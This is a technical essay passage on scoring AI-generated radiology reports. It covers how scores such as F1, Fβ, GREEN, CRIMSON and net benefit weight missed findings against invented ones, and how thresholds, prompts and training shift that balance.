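With the prompt that lists and checks facts, the grader would do better, recording 3.8 points of the 12.5-point difference. But detecting a difference that small would take about 1,000 findings in each group, compared with about 115 if the grader made no mistakes. The link between the two errors would also look weaker. In the example, the model lost 30% of true findings where it added a false one and 10% elsewhere, but this grader would record about 15% and 9%. All these rates come from clinical notes and may differ for radiology reports.

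Experiments on suppression can avoid most of this problem, because the answer given without the cue provides a list of findings to look for. If that answer mentions fluid around the lungs and an expert confirms it, the judge only has to decide whether the answer given with the cue mentions the fluid too. Shin's judges had a similarly closed question because they looked for one named emergency.

Even then, an invented finding might distract the judge from a missing one, much as a nodule distracts a radiologist. The planted-error test can't rule this out, because each flawed note had only one error. A researcher could check by giving the judge four versions of the same report: one correct, one with a finding removed, one with a false finding added, and one with both changes. If the judge detects the missing finding less often when the false one is present, it will understate displacement in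 the reports where displacement would occur.

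## How to weight missed findings against invented ones

Even when a grader counts both kinds of error correctly, someone has to decide how many invented findings are as bad as one missed finding. This ratio determines how readily a model should report a finding, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two models. Most scores in use imply a ratio without stating it.

### When to report an uncertain finding

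Suppose that a missed finding costs r times as much as an invented one, and that a model gives a finding a probability of p. If the model reports the finding, the expected cost is 1 − p, because that is the chance that the finding is absent. If the model leaves it out, the expected cost is r × p. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If missing a real finding and reporting a false one are equally harmful, the model should report any finding that is more likely present than absent. If a miss is four times as harmful, the model should report any finding with a probability above 20%, even though most findings just above that level will be false.

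In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan derives this rule for any decision between two answers. He notes that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Some classifiers rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. For these, Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

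The costs must also be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows that the cost table for a well-known dataset of German bank loans breaks this rule. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the customer would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. For medical reports, we can avoid this mistake by comparing each error with the correct answer for the same patient. The cost ratio is then how much more harm it does to miss a finding than to report it, divided by how much more harm it does to invent a finding than to leave it out.

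### Two systems and one cost ratio

In this invented example, two systems read the same 1,000 scans. Of these, 200 show one real finding each and 800 show none. System A misses 40 findings and invents 100. System B misses 80 and invents 20. All the inventions are on scans that show nothing. The total cost is r × misses + inventions, measured in inventions:

| Cost ratio (r) | System A | System B | Report nothing | Report a finding on every scan |
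|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 260 | 340 | 800 | 800 |
| 10 | 500 | 820 | 2,000 | 800 |

System B is better when r is below 2, and System A when it is above 2. If a miss is ten times as bad as an invention, B is slightly worse than a system that reports a finding on every scan.

Net benefit, a measure used to evaluate medical tests, expresses the same comparison per scan:

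net benefit = (correct findings − inventions ÷ r) ÷ number of scans

At r = 2, net benefit is (160 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.11 for A and (120 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.11 for B. A system that reports nothing has a net benefit of 0, so a negative value means the system is worse than using none. On a fixed set of scans, net benefit ranks systems in the same order as total cost, because each additional correct finding means one fewer miss.

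F1 is 0.70 for A and 0.71 for B. A more general score, Fβ, gives omissions a weight of β²:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × C ÷ [(1 + β²) × C + β² × omissions + inventions]

where C is again the number of correct findings. With β = 2, each omission counts four times, and the scores are 0.75 for A and 0.64 for B.

Setting β² equal to r, the weight of a miss relative to an invention, is right only if C stays the same. The number of real findings in a set of scans is fixed, so each additional miss also reduces C and lowers the score further. For a system with a score of F, one more miss lowers the score about as much as (1 + β² − F) ÷ F more inventions. For System A's F1, that is about 1.9 inventions, which is close to 2, so F1 nearly ties the two systems, as r = 2 does. For its F2, the number is 5.6, although β² is 4. Setting β² to 2 because r is 2 would give A 0.73 and B 0.67, even though their weighted errors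 are equal. The scores tie when β² is 1.1.

The weight F1 gives a missed finding relative to an invented one also changes with how good the system is. At an F1 of 0.5, one missed finding counts as much as three invented findings. At 0.9, it counts as much as 1.2.

Another problem is that A and B may have different thresholds for reporting a finding. B has the higher d′ (2.21, compared with 1.99 for A) but reports findings less readily. If the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread, lowering B's threshold until B missed only 40 findings would lead it to invent about 68, compared with A's 100. B would then do better than A however missed findings were weighted against invented ones. A fair comparison would choose that weighting, r, first and then set each system's threshold to suit it. This requires access to the probabilities behind a model's answers, which Lee and colleagues had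 for their decision-first model.

### Fewer inventions, more misses

A real system shows how little F1 changes when one error is traded for the other. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, built a system that first predicts a list of findings from a chest X-ray and then passes the list to a template or a small language model, which writes the report. It keeps a finding if its score reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.25 to maximise F1. They tested it on 2,346 studies, for which the radiologists' reports contained 10,410 findings. The counts of errors in this table are our own estimates from the published rates:

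| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Missed findings | Invented findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.439 | 0.540 | 4,790 | 7,180 |
| 0.25 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 5,220 | 5,630 |
| 0.30 | 0.516 | 0.459 | 5,630 | 4,480 |

Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 removes about 2,700 inventions and adds about 840 misses, but F1 stays between 0.484 and 0.489. The change is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about three inventions, which F1 doesn't measure.

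The cost rule fits these figures well. It predicts that raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25 will prevent between three and four inventions for each extra miss, and that raising it from 0.25 to 0.30 will prevent between 2.3 and three. The estimated numbers are about 3.6 and 2.8. The system's scores therefore seem to work as probabilities, and someone could choose its threshold directly from a cost ratio. However, some of the inventions may be real findings, because Seibold and colleagues counted as false anything the radiologist had not reported.

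A threshold chosen to maximise F1 can be mistaken for a judgement about harm. Lee and colleagues trained their decision-first model with a different weight on misses for each finding, calculated from the thresholds that maximised F1. By the formula above, the weight is largest for the findings that are hardest to recognise, which are not necessarily the most dangerous to miss.

In one of Seibold's cases, the patient had small pneumothoraces (pockets of air around the lungs) beside two drainage tubes. The system's score for pneumothorax was just below the threshold, and the template and the language model both reported that there was none. The template always reports no pneumothorax unless the list contains one, so a strict threshold can make it wrongly rule out a pneumothorax that scored just too low.

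Prompts can also shift the balance between missed and invented findings. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* tested models on images from which lesions had been digitally removed. Control images had an edit of the same shape elsewhere, with the lesion left intact. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image showed a polyp. Nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of images with a lesion, but they also reported the finding on 41% to 62% of images from which the lesion had been erased.

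The researchers then tried adding a warning to the prompt. It told three of the models that the question might name a finding that wasn't in the image, and that reporting such a finding was a serious error. In another version, they put four solved examples before the warning. They did not publish how many intact lesions the models denied under each prompt, but we can estimate this from the other figures if the models never asked for a better version of an erased image. "Denied" includes cases where a model declined to decide. Each cell gives the number out of 68 with no warning, with the warning, and with the warning and examples:

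| Model | Erased lesions reported | Intact lesions denied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 → 29 → 25 | 10 → 11 → 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 → 30 → 36 | 8 → 12 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 → 32 → 26 | 9 → 9 → 8 |

Across the three models, the warning removed ten reports of erased lesions and led to five more denials of real ones, so it would break even if a miss counted twice as much as an invention (r = 2). With only one run per model, differences this small can't be distinguished from random variation. Some reports of erased lesions may also have been correct, because specialists still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images they reviewed. Fewer inventions do not always mean more misses, since GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors of both kinds when it also had the examples.

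Training a model not to invent findings had a clearer drawback, because the model then missed many real ones. The same researchers trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased and intact lesions. On new images from the same collections, it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and recognised real ones about as well as the commercial models. On images from other collections, it reported 8.3% of erased lesions, compared with 31.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, but it was right on only 47.6% of images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini. An evaluation that counted only false reports would have rated MedScope-4B far above Gemini on those images. In a further test, MedScope-4B said that a pneumothorax was absent in all 100 patients who had one. The first stage of its training had included few questions about pneumothorax, and the answer to most of them was "absent".

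An experiment with unedited frames from colonoscopy videos suggests that training on edited images mainly raised the model's threshold for reporting a polyp. The version trained on edited images reported a polyp on 3 of 103 frames without one, compared with 27 for the version trained without them. But it also missed 17 more of the 103 polyps. If a miss is twice as bad as an invention, the 17 extra misses outweigh the 24 avoided inventions.

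### The weights in current scoring schemes

Radiology scores differ in how they combine the two errors. *GREEN* (2024) uses a language model to compare an AI-written report with a radiologist's, then divides the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus clinically significant errors. It weights six types of error equally, including missed and invented findings, but a miss also removes a match, as with F1. If we pool all 1,000 scans in the invented example, GREEN is 0.53 for A and 0.55 for B, and a miss counts as much as about 1.9 inventions. In practice GREEN scores each report separately, and a report with no matches gets 0, however many invented findings it contains.

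A report can also get a high GREEN score without using any information about the patient. Seibold and colleagues took the most common report in their training data and scored it as the report for every patient. On OpenI, an external set of 3,198 studies, it got 0.649, and no model given a single frontal X-ray scored higher. On their main test set it got 0.188, compared with 0.320 for the best system. Readers therefore can't interpret a GREEN score without knowing what a fixed report would score on the same patients.

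RadCliQ, an older score, combines four automatic measures to approximate radiologists' judgement. Two compare the wording and meaning of the reports, and two compare their clinical content. None of them counts missed and invented findings separately, so RadCliQ has no relative weight for the two that a hospital could inspect or change.

More recent scores take severity into account. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, give an urgent finding a weight of 1, one that changes treatment but isn't urgent 0.5, and one with little clinical effect 0.25. Harmless findings that are normal for the patient count for nothing. The weight can depend on the patient, so calcium in the aorta counts for nothing at 75 but may count as 0.5 at 25. For a patient with at least one finding that counts, the basic score is

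(weight of correct findings − weight of invented findings) ÷ weight of all real findings

with some credit removed for errors of detail, such as the wrong side of the body. When this is negative, a second formula keeps the score above −1.

A missed and an invented finding of the same severity have equal weight in this formula, so the cost ratio seems to be 1. But that holds only within a report that has real findings and a positive score. When a patient is normal, a correct report scores 1 and a report with one invented urgent finding scores −0.5, a loss of 1.5. When a patient has a single urgent finding and the model misses it, the score is 0, a loss of only 1. On scans with at most one urgent finding each, CRIMSON therefore treats a miss as two-thirds as bad as an invention:

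| Score | System A | System B | Inventions that count as much as one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | about 1.9 |
| F2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 5.6 to 6.8 |
| GREEN, all scans pooled | 0.53 | 0.55 | about 1.9 |
| CRIMSON, average per scan, if all findings are urgent | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Net benefit at r = 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 |

A system that reported nothing would have a net benefit of 0, but its average CRIMSON score on these scans would be 0.80, almost as high as System A's, because 800 of the patients are normal.

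Averaging scores over reports can also undo the severity weights. If a patient's only finding is an extra rib in the neck, with a weight of 0.25, missing it lowers the score from 1 to 0. If another patient has a tension pneumothorax and two nodules, missing the pneumothorax lowers the score only from 1 to 0.5. Adding up the weighted errors over all patients before dividing would avoid this.

It is unclear whether severity weights bring scores closer to radiologists' judgement. Baharoon and colleagues compared scores with the number of significant errors six radiologists counted in 50 cases. Weighting the errors by severity raised the Kendall correlation from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. Bologna and colleagues tested CRIMSON, which weights errors by harm, on two other sets of reports, where its correlations with experts were 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.29 to 0.43 for GREEN. They used different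 language models as judges, and one set included many kinds of scan that CRIMSON was not designed for. In the other set, the experts had counted errors, and a harm-weighted score need not match a count.

Bologna and colleagues also found that a judge usually agreed more closely with experts when it gave an overall rating than when it applied a weighted formula. An overall rating may help predict what a radiologist would think of a report, but it doesn't show how heavily missed findings are weighted relative to invented ones.

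Different hospitals may reasonably want different ratios. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a planned score, C6, with adjustable weights. These would emphasize detecting acute findings in emergency care, and describing findings precisely and comparing them with earlier scans in cancer follow-up. The company says existing scores lack explicit severity weights, although CRIMSON had introduced them four months earlier.

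An explicit table of rewards can be misleading too. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, a correct answer usually earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 2, or 4 if the model misses a critical finding. Elkan's method compares each wrong answer with the correct one, so an invention is 3 points worse than a correct answer and a critical miss is 5 points worse. That makes a critical miss about 1.7 times as bad as an invention, rather than twice as bad as the penalties suggest. For an ordinary finding, the ratio is 1. The researchers chose these numbers themselves and did not ask clinicians.

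The scoring table has a useful third option, referring the case to a person. A referral earns 0.5 points if the finding is absent and loses 0.3 if it is present. Ignoring a small bonus for marking the lesion's position, the best answer for an ordinary finding is "absent" below a probability of about 23%, "present" above about 66%, and a referral in between. For a critical finding, referral becomes the best answer at about 12%. A report could similarly list uncertain findings as possible, so the writer doesn't have to either assert or deny a pneumothorax.

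### Severity and the chance of being caught

The main argument for giving missed findings more weight than invented ones is that a reader can't detect them from the report alone. To discover that a report leaves out a lung nodule, a doctor has to read the whole scan again, which is the work the report was meant to save. A missed finding can also delay treatment until the disease is harder to treat.

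Invented findings can harm patients by leading to scans, biopsies or treatment they didn't need. A doctor who catches one still has to spend time checking and deleting it. CRIMSON reflects this by scoring a normal template at 0 when the patient has findings, and scoring a report below 0 if it would probably take more work to correct than the template. A doctor who deletes false findings all day may also lose trust in the system, or become tired and check less carefully.

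These arguments mix two things that an evaluation should measure separately, namely how much harm an error does if nobody corrects it and how likely it is to go uncorrected. Ignoring the time spent on corrections,

cost ratio = (harm of a miss × chance that it goes uncaught) ÷ (harm of an invention × chance that it goes uncaught)

Suppose missed and invented findings are equally harmful if uncaught, and reviewers catch 80% of invented findings but only 20% of missed ones. Then 80% of missed findings go uncaught, compared with 20% of invented ones, so a missed finding does four times as much harm on average. If reviewers catch both equally often, the average harm is the same.

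The limited evidence on these two factors does not clearly favour a high ratio. Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. Reviewing a scan could be different, because the doctor would have to find the missing abnormality in an image. In Asgari's study of clinical notes, an invention was about 2.6 times as likely as an omission to count as major. If only major errors matter, an omission would have to go uncaught about 2.6 times as often as an invention to do as much harm on average. In Wu's study of medical advice, omissions made up most of the severe errors, but that share depends on how many omissions there were as well as how harmful each one was.

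Doctors who rate severity should judge each error as if nobody would correct it. If their ratings already allow for the chance that a colleague will notice the error, multiplying by that chance would count it twice. They should also rate reports that wrongly deny a finding separately from reports that don't mention it. The sentence "no pneumothorax" gives a careful reader something to check, but it may lead a hurried reader not to look.

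Reviewers may be less likely to catch an omission when a system rarely invents findings. In Moher's letter-search experiment, people with a usually reliable cue missed more targets when the cue pointed elsewhere. Doctors might likewise search less carefully when a report is nearly always right about what it includes. Reducing inventions would then make each remaining omission more dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI-written reports, but the possibility is a reason to measure how often reviewers catch errors with the system they will use.

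### Whether a suppressed finding needs its own score

A patient with an unreported collapsed lung is in the same danger whether a misleading note suppressed the finding or the model could never detect it. A suppressed finding should therefore count the same as any other miss in the total error score. If it carried an extra penalty, a system that misses ten findings because of a cue would rank below one that misses the same ten with or without the cue, even though their patients are equally badly off.

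Counting suppressed findings separately is still useful because they may be easier to recover. If a model reports a finding without a note but omits it with one, a hospital can remove the note, change the prompt or run the model twice. None of these would help with a finding the model never detects. A separate count also shows harm that the totals can hide, since a cue can help the model find some abnormalities while making it omit others.

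A paired report would compare two readings of the same scans and list which findings the model kept, lost and added. Continuing the invented example, suppose System A reads its 1,000 scans again, once without a cue and once with a misleading note. Each column compares the new reading with its first one:

| Compared with the first reading | Second reading, no cue | Second reading, misleading note |
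|---|---|---|
| Real findings kept | 148 | 140 |
| Real findings lost | 12 | 20 |
| Real findings added | 12 | 10 |
| False findings kept | 70 | 70 |
| False findings dropped | 30 | 30 |
| False findings added | 30 | 60 |
| Total missed | 40 | 50 |
| Total invented | 100 | 130 |
| Total cost at r = 2 | 180 | 230 |

The totals show only that the note adds ten misses and 30 inventions. The rows above them show that the model loses 20 real findings with the note, about 12 of which we would expect it to lose in a plain rerun.

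The report should also name each lost finding, give its severity, and record whether the model added a false finding to the same scan. It should mark findings that the model denied or misnamed, because these need different corrections from findings it left out. A hospital could then limit the number of lost urgent findings as well as the weighted total of errors. Without that separate limit, a note that prevented 60 invented findings but made the model miss 20 collapsed lungs would count as an improvement at r = 2.

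A suppressed finding might deserve more weight than an ordinary miss because the doctor who checks the report could be less likely to catch it. The note that misled the model may also mislead the doctor, and a conspicuous abnormality could distract them both. The ratio used to weight missed findings against invented ones already includes the chance that a miss goes uncaught, so researchers should measure that chance for suppressed findings rather than add a penalty in advance.

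Displacement would also change when a model should report an uncertain finding. Suppose that missing a true finding is four times as bad as inventing a false one, and that each false finding causes the model to drop 0.2 true ones on average. If only false findings displace others, the weight of an invented finding rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. The model should then report a finding only if its probability of being true is above 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 4), or about 31%, rather than 20%. The weight of 1.8 should be used only to set this threshold. An evaluation that counts missed findings already includes the displaced ones, so it should still give each invented finding a weight of 1.
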